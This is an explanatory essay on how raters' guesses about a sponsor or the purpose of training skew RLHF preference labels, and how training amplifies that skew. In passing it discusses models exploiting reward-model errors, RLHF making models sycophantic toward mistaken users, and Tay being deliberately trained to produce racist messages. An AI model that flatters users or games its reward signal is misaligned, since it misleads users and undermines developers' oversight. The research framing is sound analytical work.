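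Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) recruited 217 people on Prolific for the first of two experiments in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*. Each person responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10, half presented as coming from an AI and half as coming from another participant. The offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers classed anything up to $3 as unfair. They told 110 randomly chosen people that their choices would train an AI that they would face in a later session. In every round, these people saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI". The control group of 103 heard nothing about training.

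People who thought they were training an AI rejected more unfair offers than the control group did, but about as many fair ones. Whether an offer supposedly came from an AI or a person made no significant difference. The paper shows the rejection rates only in charts, but its test statistics imply that the two groups' average rates for unfair offers differed by roughly 0.36 SD.

In the second experiment, the researchers told 127 people that they would later face the AI they trained, told 107 that only other participants would face it, and told a control group of 101 nothing about training. The first two groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group, by roughly 0.62 and 0.69 SD respectively. They also rejected slightly more of the offers classed as fair, probably because some of them turned down offers of $4.

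Participants in these experiments gave up little money when they rejected unfair offers. The researchers picked one round at random and paid each participant 5% of what they had earned in it. Rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents if that round was picked, or about 0.6 cents on average. Treiman and colleagues accept that people might behave differently if they had more to lose. This is less of a problem when applying the result to preference labels, because raters normally lose no money by choosing the cautious ibuprofen answer.

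The same researchers reported five studies in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024). Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to their university's article, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (WashU). People again changed their behaviour to train the AI to make fair proposals, whether or not they could benefit from the training.

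The change also persisted after the training ended. GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* reports that participants returned two or three days later and played as they had during the training, even though the researchers had told them they were no longer training an AI. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behaviour had become a habit. Some people may also have wanted to be consistent with their earlier choices.

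If preference labels work the same way, a rater who moves from a training project to an evaluation project may keep choosing the way she did on the training project. A developer that stopped mentioning the labels' purpose halfway through a contract might see no change in the labels and wrongly conclude that mentioning it had never affected them.

### What were the participants trying to do?

Self-interest could explain only part of the results of the first experiment of 2023. Participants expected to face the AI they were training, at three times the bonus rate, so they might earn more by teaching it to make generous offers. In an article from TRIADS, a data science institute at the same university, Kool describes people realising that it is worth giving up a little money now to "cash in" at the next session. But people who would never meet the AI rejected unfair offers about as often as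 those who would.

*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) describes three experiments in which participants trained an AI to respond to proposals rather than make them. In a later session, either the participants or other people would make proposals to this AI. Participants rejected unfair offers during training, even though those who would later make the proposals could have kept more money by teaching the AI to accept such offers.

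Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people rely on intuition when they train an AI. An earlier paper, *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers*, gives the idea some support by linking acceptance to deliberate, analytic thinking. But someone who wants people to share money fairly might also think carefully and reject unfair offers in order to train the AI to do the same.

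It's therefore unclear how much the participants thought about the AI. The researchers did not ask them about their motives. Kool told WashU that the experiment may simply have brought out people's natural tendency to reject offers that seem unfair, without making them think about future consequences.

Some participants may have trained a fair AI for strangers in the hope that strangers were doing the same for them, since everyone knew there might be a second session. Treiman and colleagues suggest testing this by running the experiment with only one session, so that no participant could expect to benefit from other people's training.

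Participants may also have wanted to look fair. The webcam picture could have made them feel watched, so the researchers removed it in one of the later experiments. GovTech reports that people training the AI still gave up money to make it fairer. This makes the picture an unlikely cause, but participants may still have wanted to look good, because they knew that someone would use their choices as an example for a machine and most people would rather set a good example.

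The experiments provide the least evidence on whether participants were doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Although the researchers didn't say what the AI should learn, a participant offered $1 next to a reminder that she is training an AI can easily guess that the study is about fairness. The control group saw the same offers without the reminder.

The size of the effect counts against demand as the main cause. When de Quidt and colleagues asked people to answer a certain way as a favour, answers moved by only about 0.3 SD in each direction, and they moved much less when the researchers only said which answer they expected. The comparison is loose because the tasks were different, and people may comply more readily when the answer they think researchers want also makes them look good. A better test would be to tell some participants that the researchers expect people training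 an AI to accept more unfair offers. If these participants still rejected more unfair offers than the control group, demand would be a poor explanation.

The most natural explanation for the behaviour of people who trained the AI for others is still that they wanted it to be fair. They may have had other motives too, and the experiments don't show how much each one contributed.

### Most people skip the explanation

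*Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) varied whether people playing the ultimatum game could choose to have their data train an AI, and whether they could read about how it would be used. Most people agreed to the training, and most chose not to read the information. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read the information rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, long and short explanations led to similar reading times and similar changes in behaviour.

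The researchers conclude that information about AI training changes people's behaviour only when they engage with it. But participants chose whether to read it, and those who did may already have cared more about fairness or been more careful in general. Some of the difference between readers and non-readers could therefore have existed before the study.

Still, the result suggests that a single sentence in a task description influences people less than a reminder on every screen. Many of the Prolific workers who labelled conversations for Hahm and colleagues may have skipped the line about improving AI systems. But a contractor who discusses the model with its developers every day is unlikely to forget what her labels are for.

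Knowing the purpose can also affect who provides data. *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) studies contributors to the photo site Unsplash whose work became training data for commercial AI. It points out that people can limit access to their existing work, create different things or stop creating. Raters who dislike a project's purpose can likewise turn it down, and the developer will never see the labels they would have given.

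### Is a label distorted if the rater is trying to teach?

Suppose a rater with no health problems would prefer the blunt ibuprofen answer for herself, but chooses the cautious one because she remembers that the AI will give similar answers to strangers, including people with kidney disease. The purpose cue has changed her label, but she hasn't tried to guess what the sponsor wants, so her label isn't distorted in the way a label based on such a guess would be.

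Whether the change is useful depends on what the developer wants to know. The rater's first reaction is probably the better guide to which answers users will like, but a developer that wants to know how an AI should answer medical questions from strangers may prefer the choice she makes on reflection. The developer has to decide which of these it wants to learn and ask raters about that.

Treiman and colleagues treat the behaviour of people who aren't training an AI as the standard, and describe departures from it as a problem for systems meant to learn people's preferences. Treiman gave GovTech the example of drivers who take extra care because they know they are training a self-driving car. The car might learn to drive perfectly but be more dangerous in a city where everyone else speeds through yellow lights. Its training data need to reflect what people actually do, but an AI that answers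 medical questions doesn't need to copy how casually people treat their own health.

A developer that wants raters' considered standards may not get them, because a rater who is trying to steer the model can exaggerate. Suppose she thinks the cautious ibuprofen answer is slightly better, but also thinks the model has become too cautious overall. She may choose the blunt answer to correct this, even though it is neither the answer she considers better nor the one she would like to read.

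Some ultimatum game players may have rejected offers they found tolerable, such as $3, to teach the AI to offer $5. They had to guess what effect a rejection would have, because the researchers hadn't explained how the AI would learn. Treiman and colleagues expect that people would adapt if they knew how it learned. They suggest, for instance, that players might reject more offers from an AI that aimed to maximise its own earnings.

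People also disagree about what an AI should learn. Most would agree that offering $1 out of $10 is stingy, but Treiman and colleagues note that people dispute whether fair kidney allocation should prioritize waiting time, age or urgency. Some people may also want to teach an AI to behave badly. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately trained Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist and antisemitic messages. Telling raters that their answers train an AI could therefore push their labels in opposite directions, especially on political questions.

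Telling people that their answers train an AI may affect ordinary preference labels less than it affected choices in the ultimatum game. Without that information, players were dividing money for themselves, so learning about the training gave them a new reason to think about other people. Raters already have to judge which response is better, often on behalf of an imagined user. Most contractors also know that they are training an AI, so telling them may have little effect. Knowing about the training may matter more when a developer combines contractors' labels with clicks from chatbot users who just picked the response they liked.

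### How far can instructions and screen design move a label?

Researchers have also tried to change preference labels on purpose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* describes three kinds of human study based on a simple driving game. A delivery vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rules, watched pairs of short clips and chose the clip they preferred in each pair.

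The researchers tried to make people choose between clips using one of two rules. Under the "partial return" rule, the better clip is the one where the vehicle scores more points. Under the "regret" rule, it is the one where the vehicle's moves are closer to the best available. The rules can give different answers, for example when one clip shows the vehicle collecting coins on a detour and the other shows it heading straight for a destination it hasn't yet reached.

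In one study, researchers showed 39 people each clip's points and 43 people each clip's regret, without telling them to use the numbers. Each group's choices fitted the corresponding rule significantly better than did the choices of 42 people who saw no numbers. The numbers may have influenced people partly as a demand cue, because participants could infer that the researchers displayed them for a reason. But they also spared people difficult arithmetic, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

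Teaching participants a rule and letting them practise also worked, although each group had only ten people. When the researchers then gave them a new game about a spaceship, people taught to add up points still followed that rule more closely than the control group did, but people taught to calculate regret did not follow theirs more closely. The researchers suspect that calculating regret tired them out. The control group's choices were also already fairly close to the regret rule, which left less room for improvement.

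In the third kind of study, researchers changed only the question participants answered about each pair. This sometimes brought choices closer to the intended rule, but the change was statistically significant only for certain rules and settings. Rewording a question is much closer to what happens on a real labelling screen than displaying a hidden score, and its effect was the least consistent of the three.

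*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* also cites the ultimatum game experiments as evidence that data labellers often adjust their labels when they believe a system will learn from them, and sometimes override their own judgment to teach it the norms they want. That claim goes beyond the experiments, in which participants divided money rather than labelling data. But the paper's own results are consistent with its broader point that preference labels resemble survey answers more than observations of fixed preferences.

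Labels can change when nobody is trying to influence them. Beck's doctoral dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), describes an experiment in which a large group of people labelled hate speech. Their labels differed significantly depending on whether the classification questions appeared on one screen or two. Beck also found that people became slightly less likely to label a statement as hateful or offensive as they worked through the task.

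In another of Beck's experiments, people checked labels they believed an AI had produced. They were less likely to correct a mistake if they also had to supply the right value, probably more to save effort than to please anyone. People who were more sceptical of AI checked the labels more accurately, but Beck measured scepticism rather than assigning it, so other differences between people could explain the result.

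None of these experiments shows how much a hidden cue would change preference labels. With an open instruction, people know which answer to give and that giving it is part of the job, whereas a hint works as intended only if the rater notices it, interprets it correctly and wants to comply. The experiments with taught rules show that people can apply a standard someone else has chosen, but not how often they would do so without being asked.

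These experiments also don't set a firm upper limit on the effect of hidden cues. Calculating regret is hard, and people who had practised it in one game failed to apply it in another. A rater who believes her client likes caution can act on that belief without arithmetic, and could easily carry it over from medical questions to legal ones.

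## How do shifted labels change the trained model?

Developers train models on raters' choices without knowing why the raters made them. If raters keep choosing cautious answers because they think the client likes caution, how much the finished model changes depends on what the reward model learns from those choices and how hard the developer trains the language model to score well on the reward model.

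### A term for the sponsor's wishes

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a rater's choice depends only on the scores of the two responses. One more term lets it depend on the sponsor's supposed wishes as well:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B + δ(s_A − s_B))

Here s is 1 if a response has a feature that raters think the sponsor wants, such as a line about seeing a pharmacist, and 0 if it doesn't. The number δ is how strongly raters lean towards that feature, in the same units as the scores. If only A has the pharmacist line, the lean adds δ in A's favour. If both responses have it, or neither does, s_A − s_B is zero and the lean makes no difference.

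Goodwill towards the sponsor, like a maker's reputation, cancels out when raters compare two responses from the sponsor's model, because it adds the same bonus to both. It remains in scores for single responses and in comparisons with a competitor's model. Training on single-response scores may still do little harm, because adding the same bonus to every response doesn't change their ranking.

A lean towards a feature doesn't cancel out. The developer doesn't know about the lean, so they fit the usual formula without δ, and the best-fitting scores are r + δs. Each response with the pharmacist line gets its honest score plus δ. These scores reproduce the raters' choices exactly, so a reward model that fits its labels well may still contain a large lean.

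The reward model can learn about δ only from pairs in which one response has the feature and the other doesn't. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) calls these "mixed pairs" in its analysis of how raters' bias makes models more flattering. Even if only one pair in ten is mixed, a reward model trained on enough labels still adds the full δ to every response with the feature. Having fewer mixed pairs just makes its estimate of δ less precise.

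### How large could the lean be?

Demand experiments report effects in standard deviations, which need converting into Bradley–Terry scores. One way is to imagine that a rater forms an overall impression of how much better A is than B, and picks A if the impression is positive. Her impression equals the true difference in scores plus some random variation. Her choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly if the random variation has a logistic distribution, whose standard deviation is π/√3, or about 1.81. A cue that moves impressions by g standard deviations therefore produces a lean of:

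δ = g × π/√3

In the meta-analysis by Coles and colleagues, explicit cues had an average effect of g = 0.21, which gives a δ of about 0.38. On a mixed pair that would otherwise split evenly, 59 out of 100 raters would then choose the response with the feature. Woodley and colleagues measured an effect of 0.07 standard deviations for one of their cues, which gives a δ of about 0.127 and a split of 53 to 47.

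The same lean changes fewer choices when one response is clearly better. If 88% of raters would honestly prefer the blunt answer, a δ of 0.38 towards caution reduces this to about 83%. But the fitted score difference still shrinks by 0.38, as it would for a close pair.

This conversion is rough because it treats the spread of answers among people in an experiment as if it were the random variation in raters' impressions of one pair, and the two could differ considerably.

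### Why more raters don't help

If 100 independent raters with a lean of 0.38 judge an even pair, the share choosing caution will typically be within about 5 percentage points of 59%. With 10,000 raters it will typically be within half a point, so adding raters makes the developer more certain of the wrong number. Only raters who lean the other way would bring the average back towards 50%.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate what happens when stress biases only some of the labels. If stress affects 20% of labels and raises the chance of choosing one kind of response by 15 percentage points in those labels, that kind's overall share rises from 50% to 53%. The fitted difference in scores is then about 0.12, close to the difference implied by the smaller of the two demand effects.

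Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also point out that raters who share working conditions tend to judge alike, so each extra rater adds less information. In their example, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. Their labels provide about as much information as those of 48 independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these numbers for illustration and note that nobody has directly measured this correlation. The correlation would not change the 3-point shift in their model, but it would make the shift harder to detect.

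### How training multiplies a small lean

A model that gave the cautious answer 59% of the time would hardly alarm anyone. But training doesn't aim to copy the split in the labels. It aims to make the model write responses that score well, subject to a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The standard objective is to maximise:

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E[r] is the average score of the model's responses. The model in training is π, the model it started from is π_ref, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far π's probabilities have moved from π_ref's. The number β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers include the penalty because a model trained on the score alone may exploit errors in the reward model. A lean that the reward model has learned is such an error, so the penalty limits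 how far the language model can exploit it.

Lambert derives the model that does best on this objective:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here y is a response to a given prompt, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies the original model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's score. If the reward model adds δ to that score, it multiplies this factor by exp(δ/β).

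Suppose the pharmacist line is otherwise neutral, meaning that answers with and without it have the same range of honest scores in the same proportions. The odds of the line appearing, which are the share of answers with it divided by the share without it, then change as follows:

new odds = old odds × exp(δ/β)

If 20% of the original model's answers include the line, the odds are 0.25. With a δ of 0.38 and a β of 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of exp(3.8), or about 44.7, to about 11.2, and the share rises to 92%. With a δ of 0.127 and the same β, the odds grow by a factor of about 3.6 and the share rises to 47%.

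Training stops at 92% because going further would raise the penalty more than the average score. Going from 20% to 92% raises the score by 0.27 and the penalty by 0.12. Going from 92% to 100% would raise the score by another 0.03 and the penalty by another 0.04.

The result depends heavily on β:

| Lean (δ) | Split on an even mixed pair | Final share, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
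| 0.127 | 53 to 47 | 22% | 24% | 47% | 76% |
| 0.38 | 59 to 41 | 27% | 35% | 92% | 99.8% |

All of these shares start at 20%. Only the ratio of δ to β matters, so a β of 0.1 can mean strong training in one project and weak training in another. A developer that doubled all the scores would also have to double β to get the same model.

The effect also depends on how often the original model shows a feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that a response with zero probability in the original model keeps zero probability after training, so raters' guesses about the sponsor can't introduce a habit that the model never shows. With a δ of 0.38 and a β of 0.1, a feature that starts in one in 1,000 answers ends up in about 4%, while one that starts in half ends up in 98%.

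Few features are exactly neutral. Suppose raters honestly dislike the pharmacist line and would choose it in only 38% of otherwise equal pairs. Training would then reduce the line's share from 20% to about 0.2% without the lean, but to about 8% with it. If raters would honestly choose the line 62% of the time, training would raise its share to 97% without the lean and above 99% with it. The lean multiplies the odds by 44.7 in both cases, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also show for bias from stress. But users would be most likely to notice a difference when raters have no strong honest preference.

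### Why a real model may change less, or more

The 92% figure assumes an ideal case in which the reward model has learned the lean exactly from unlimited labels and training has found the best possible model. A real reward model might miss a weak lean because it sees a limited number of mixed pairs, and developers may stop training long before the model reaches the optimum. They may also combine the reward model with other kinds of training, or notice that every medical answer now mentions a pharmacist and correct this.

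The assumption that the feature is neutral can also fail because of a few exceptional responses. When β is small, training favours the highest scores so strongly that these responses can outweigh the averages. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can reverse the direction of change. Suppose every cautious answer scores 0.38, all of it due to the lean. One blunt answer in 100 is outstanding and scores 1, and the rest score 0, so the average blunt answer scores only 0.01. With a β of 0.1, training would still cut the share of cautious answers from 20% to about 5%, because the outstanding blunt answers would take most of the probability.

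Repeated rounds of training can also push a model further than the calculation for a single round suggests. Developers sometimes train in several rounds and measure the penalty in each round from the previous round's model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, in theory, k such rounds have the same effect as one round with β divided by k. With a β of 0.5 and a δ of 0.38, the share of answers with the pharmacist line would rise from 20% to 35% after one round and to 92% after five. The paper's experiments matched this prediction for the reward model's scores, but the true reward was significantly higher with repeated rounds than with a lower β.

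The problem remains when developers train without a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to do this, trains the model directly on the labelled pairs using the same formula for the best model, as *From Approximation to Emergence* explains. In the ideal case, the lean would change the model by the same amount, but the developer would have no separate reward model to inspect for it.

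### How raters' bias can make a model more flattering

No published study seems to have traced a sponsor effect from the labels to a trained model. The closest research concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. For sycophancy, s in the formula would mark responses that agree with the user, and δ would be the raters' lean towards agreement.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favor agreeable responses either because these can feel more supportive or because the raters may share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes are an important reason, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, as chatbot users do when they choose between two answers. Shapira and colleagues did not test this conjecture.

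They connect the raters' choices to the model's behaviour in two steps. First, they average over all mixed pairs the log-odds that a rater chooses the agreeing response. If the choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, this average equals the mean score of agreeing responses minus the mean score of correcting ones. They then show that, if this difference is positive, weak training makes agreement more common.

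A feature can win most comparisons and still have a negative gap. Suppose the cautious answer gets 60% of the votes in nine mixed pairs out of ten. In the tenth, it tells someone with a mild headache to call an ambulance and gets only 1%. Caution wins about 54% of all votes, but the log-odds are about +0.41 in each of the nine pairs and −4.6 in the tenth, so the average is about −0.1. Weak training on these labels would make caution slightly less common overall, even though the reward model would still score the cautious answer higher in the nine ordinary pairs. A developer that only counts how often the cautious answer wins could therefore misjudge how training will change the model.

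Shapira and colleagues tested the second step with three public reward models. They took prompts in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. They then had a separate language model write several responses to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from a larger number of responses made sycophancy more common on prompts where agreement had scored higher and less common on the others. A version of the language model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

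These results support the claim that a gap in the reward model's scores predicts how behaviour will change. They are weaker evidence that raters caused the gap, because Shapira and colleagues did not vary the labels. The researchers also used different instructions to produce the agreeing and correcting responses, and they acknowledge that the reward models may have scored the agreeing responses higher because of their encouraging style.

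A bias towards what the sponsor seems to want should be easier to see in a model's answers than a bias towards users' opinions. Sycophancy pushes answers in opposite directions for users with opposite opinions, so it can disappear in an average over all users. Raters who think a company likes caution will make its model's medical answers more cautious for everyone, so that shift remains in the average.

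### What happens when someone swaps the labels

Another way to study the effect of bad labels is to corrupt them deliberately, as Wu (2026) did with both human choices and training data in *Aligning to Illusions*.

In the first experiment, 50 people recruited on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and were sometimes asked to explain their choice. On four of the 20 trials, the next page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%).

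Some participants may have noticed more than they reported. After 35% of the swaps, they gave reasons that fitted the response they had chosen, and after 21% they gave reasons that fitted the swapped one. Most of the remaining explanations were too vague to match to either. In all, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including in a questionnaire at the end. Participants who noticed a swap might have thought it was a technical fault or not wanted to make a fuss. The page also showed only one response, without its original label, which made it hard to compare the two. Still, as in the Bangalore interviews, people's explanations were a poor check on their choices.

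Wu then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on about 160,000 preference labels from a public Anthropic dataset, after swapping a random share of the labels. Wu measured the reward signal as the average difference in score between the preferred and rejected responses in test pairs with unswapped labels. Swapping 16% of the training labels halved this signal in the smaller model, while the larger one needed 33%.

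The reward model's accuracy, the usual measure of its quality, hardly changed. Accuracy is how often the model gives the higher score to the response that raters preferred. In the smaller model, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were swapped and by 4.5 points when 30% were swapped.

The Bradley–Terry formula helps explain the contrast. If raters split 60 to 40 on a pair and someone swaps a quarter of their labels at random, the split becomes 55 to 45. The fitted difference in scores falls by half, from 0.41 to 0.20, but the same response still scores higher. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it can stay high while the differences shrink.

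Swapping labels did the most harm in close pairs, where the two responses had similar scores. When Wu swapped the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest differences in score, the reward signal nearly vanished. Swapping the 30% with the largest differences left it mostly intact. In the smaller model, the first swap changed which response scored higher in 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for the second. What raters think the sponsor wants should also influence them most in close pairs. But Wu reversed every label in the group, which is a much larger change than persuading a few more raters in 100 to choose the cautious response.

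In a further test, the smaller reward models each picked the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt. The model trained with half its labels swapped picked no better than chance, as judged by the model trained on the original labels. Yet the scores it gave its picks kept rising as it had more responses to choose from. A developer that watches only its reward model's scores could likewise see them rise steadily while training mainly makes responses more cautious.

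None of this measures a sponsor effect. The software changed the displayed choice, so participants did not change their minds to please anyone, and Wu did not compare sponsors. The swaps in the main training experiment also had no particular direction. Randomly swapping 9 labels in 100 would leave an even pair even and make the reward model less confident overall. A lean of 0.38 also changes about 9 labels in 100 on such a pair, but all in the same direction, which makes the reward model more confident in a false preference.

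Test accuracy might be an even worse guide to a lean than it was to Wu's swaps. If the same raters labelled the test pairs, the test labels would have the same lean, and a reward model that learned to add δ would predict them better than one that learned the raters' honest preferences.

### When the choice of raters changes the majority

A developer might instead try to improve its labels by dropping unreliable raters. Ghafouri and colleagues examined how this would change the harm judgments in *PluriHarms*, a public dataset from Li, Mire and colleagues (2026). In that dataset, 100 people on Prolific scored each of 150 requests to an AI, many of them borderline, from 0 (harmless) to 100 (extremely harmful).

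Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. They called a rater inconsistent if her scores within a theme varied a lot compared with random selections of her own scores. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half.

The researchers then simulated a small project by repeatedly drawing five raters and checking whether most of them had scored a request above 50. They report that removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority label for 18.6% of the requests. But in their appendix, using only consistent raters changed the label for only 17 of the 150 requests (11%), and using only inconsistent raters changed it for 11. The 18.6% figure seems to combine the two comparisons, which total 28 requests, or about 18.7%.

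The word "inconsistent" may also be unfair to some of these raters. The dataset deliberately includes requests ranging from innocent to plainly dangerous. A rater who carefully distinguishes mild from severe requests about the same subject can look less consistent than one who marks the whole subject as harmful. Dropping the careful rater would make the labels stricter but not necessarily more accurate.

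The simulation in this study shows that changing who is in a small group of raters can reverse the group's verdict on borderline cases. A sponsor's name could do the same by changing who signs up, but this study doesn't measure a sponsor effect either. Everyone rated the requests under the same conditions, and the researchers sorted people by their scores, not by what they knew or believed about a sponsor. The raters also judged single requests rather than comparing responses. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

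### Subtracting the lean

If a developer suspects that its reward model overvalues a feature, it can correct the scores before training the language model. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest correction that stops training from making agreement with mistaken users more common. That correction is to subtract a fixed penalty from the score of every response that agrees with the user's mistake. For an otherwise neutral feature such as the pharmacist line, the penalty would equal δ, and the line would stay in 20% of answers.

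The correction requires a reliable way to detect the feature. A detector that searched for the word "pharmacist" would miss "ask your doctor", so training could teach the model to use that phrase instead. Shapira and colleagues did not test their version in training, although they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

A penalty that holds a feature at its original level can also remove too much. Some raters may have chosen the pharmacist line because they thought it would help the person asking, and the developer would want to keep that part of their preference. To remove only the part due to the sponsor, the developer would have to subtract exactly δ, which it can't work out from its existing labels.

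## How can a developer measure the effect in its own labels?

A developer controls what raters learn about a project, so it can estimate how much of δ comes from the sponsor's name by telling only some raters who is paying. This experiment seems to be missing from the literature.

### Setting up the experiment

The developer should randomise by rater rather than by response pair, because a rater who sees the sponsor's name beside one pair will still remember it when she judges the next.

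Each rater gets one of four introductions at random. Two name the developer, and two say "a technology company". In each pair, one introduction also says that the rater's choices will train an AI model, and the other doesn't mention a purpose. The purpose line should stay on every screen, because many people skip an explanation that appears only once. Both descriptions of the developer are true, so nobody has to lie to raters, and the vendor can name the developer to everyone at the end.

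Raters should see the introduction only after they accept the job, so that the name can't affect who takes part. A developer that also wants to measure selection can randomise the recruitment advertisement in a separate experiment.

The raters should also be new to the project. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from a network of political scientists, warns about "pretreated" people, who encountered the information before the experiment began. Long-serving raters may already have guessed the client's name, which would hide the effect of revealing it.

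Every group gets the same guidelines and the same pool of pairs. If the pool holds 500 pairs and each rater labels a random 50, the result won't depend on a few unusual pairs. The pool should mix responses from several companies' models, and every rater should know this, so that the sponsor's name doesn't also suggest whose model wrote the responses.

Before collecting any labels, the developer writes down which features it will compare, such as referrals to a professional, hedging and refusals. People who can't see the raters' choices then mark which responses have each feature. The developer chooses the features first because if it tested 20 of them afterwards at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, it could expect about one false positive even if the name had no effect.

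The outcome for each feature is how often raters choose the response that has it, counting only pairs in which the other response lacks it. If raters who know the name choose the response with the pharmacist line in 53% of these pairs and the other raters choose it in 50%, knowing the name has added about ln(53/47), or 0.12, to δ.

### Asking raters what they believed

If the two groups give similar labels, the name may have had no effect, or raters may not have noticed it. The developer can find out by asking raters, after the last pair, who they thought was paying, how sure they were, and whether they thought the client wanted more warnings, fewer or neither. Asking earlier would make them think about the client while labeling.

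Inattention is common enough to matter. Mummolo and Peterson asked people to pick each study's hypothesis from a menu of six or seven. About 33% of those who had received no information picked the right one. In two of the experiments, telling people the hypothesis raised the share who picked correctly by only 14 and 19 percentage points, so many people failed to recognise a hypothesis they had read minutes earlier.

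| Did the name change what raters believed? | Did it change their labels? | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A sponsor effect |
| Yes | No | Little or no effect, if the experiment was large enough |
| No | No | A failed manipulation, which settles nothing |
| No | Yes | Chance, or raters who won't say what they believed |

A developer can also use the belief answers to adjust for a manipulation that changed only some raters' beliefs. Suppose 70% of the named group think the developer is paying, compared with 20% of the other group. The name has then changed the beliefs of about 50 raters in 100. If it also moved the labels by 3 percentage points overall, the effect on those 50 is about 3 / 0.5 = 6 points. This calculation assumes that the name affects labels only through the belief and makes nobody less likely to hold it.

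Dropping raters because of what they say afterwards would be a mistake. In one of Woodley and colleagues' experiments, between 12% and 24% of people, depending on the group, worked out that the study was about researchers' expectations. Removing them would have made the groups no longer comparable.

### How many raters it takes

A move from 50% to 53% is worth detecting because, in the earlier example with a β of 0.1, a lean of about that size raised the share of answers with the pharmacist line from 20% to 47%. The number of labels each group needs is roughly:

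n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 0.50 and 0.53. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold, which limits how often the experiment finds a difference when there is none. The 0.84 comes from setting the power, the chance of finding a difference that exists, at 80%. The formula gives about 4,350 labels per group.

The formula assumes that the labels are independent, as if 4,350 people had each labelled one pair. Labels from the same rater tend to be alike, because some people like caution more than others. The intra-rater correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is 0 if a rater's labels resemble each other no more than they resemble other raters' labels, and 1 if each rater always makes the same kind of choice. Even a ρ of 0.02 means that, when half of all labels favour caution, raters' personal rates of choosing caution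 have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points.

If each rater gives m labels, the developer has to multiply n by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 50 labels per rater and a ρ of 0.02, the design effect is 1.98. Each group then needs about 8,600 labels, or 173 raters. Other values give quite different answers:

| Mixed pairs per rater | Raters per group, ρ = 0.02 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.10 |
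|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 514 | 632 | 828 |
| 50 | 173 | 301 | 514 |
| 200 | 109 | 239 | 455 |

Only mixed pairs count, so if each rater labels 50 pairs but only ten are mixed for the feature being measured, the top row applies. Extra labels from the same raters also help less and less. If ρ is 0.02, the developer needs at least about 87 raters per group, however many pairs each one labels. The developer should therefore estimate ρ from its past labels before deciding how many raters to hire.

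A "group" here means everyone who sees the name, or everyone who doesn't. The same 346 raters can also test the purpose line, because half of each group reads it. Testing whether the name matters more when raters know the purpose takes four times as many raters, or nearly 1,400, if that difference is also 3 points. Testing four features instead of one, with a stricter significance threshold of 1.25% for each, raises the number of raters per group from 173 to 245.

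If raters share a chat channel, one who knows the client's name can tell the rest and spoil the comparison, so the developer should give everyone on a team the same introduction. But teammates may label similarly. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply the same design effect to raters who share working conditions. In teams of ten, even a correlation of 0.005 between teammates would raise the requirement from 173 raters to about 370.

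Large effects require far fewer raters to detect. About 20 raters per group would usually be enough to detect a change from 50% to 59%, the shift implied by the average demand effect in the meta-analysis by Coles and colleagues.

### Showing that an effect is negligible

To show that the sponsor's name is harmless, the developer needs an equivalence test. A statistically insignificant difference isn't enough, because the experiment may just have been too small.

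The developer first chooses a margin, the largest effect it would be willing to ignore, such as 3 points in either direction. It then runs two one-sided tests, one for whether the effect is below +3 points and one for whether it is above −3 points. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the developer can call the effect smaller than the margin. This is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −3 and +3 points.

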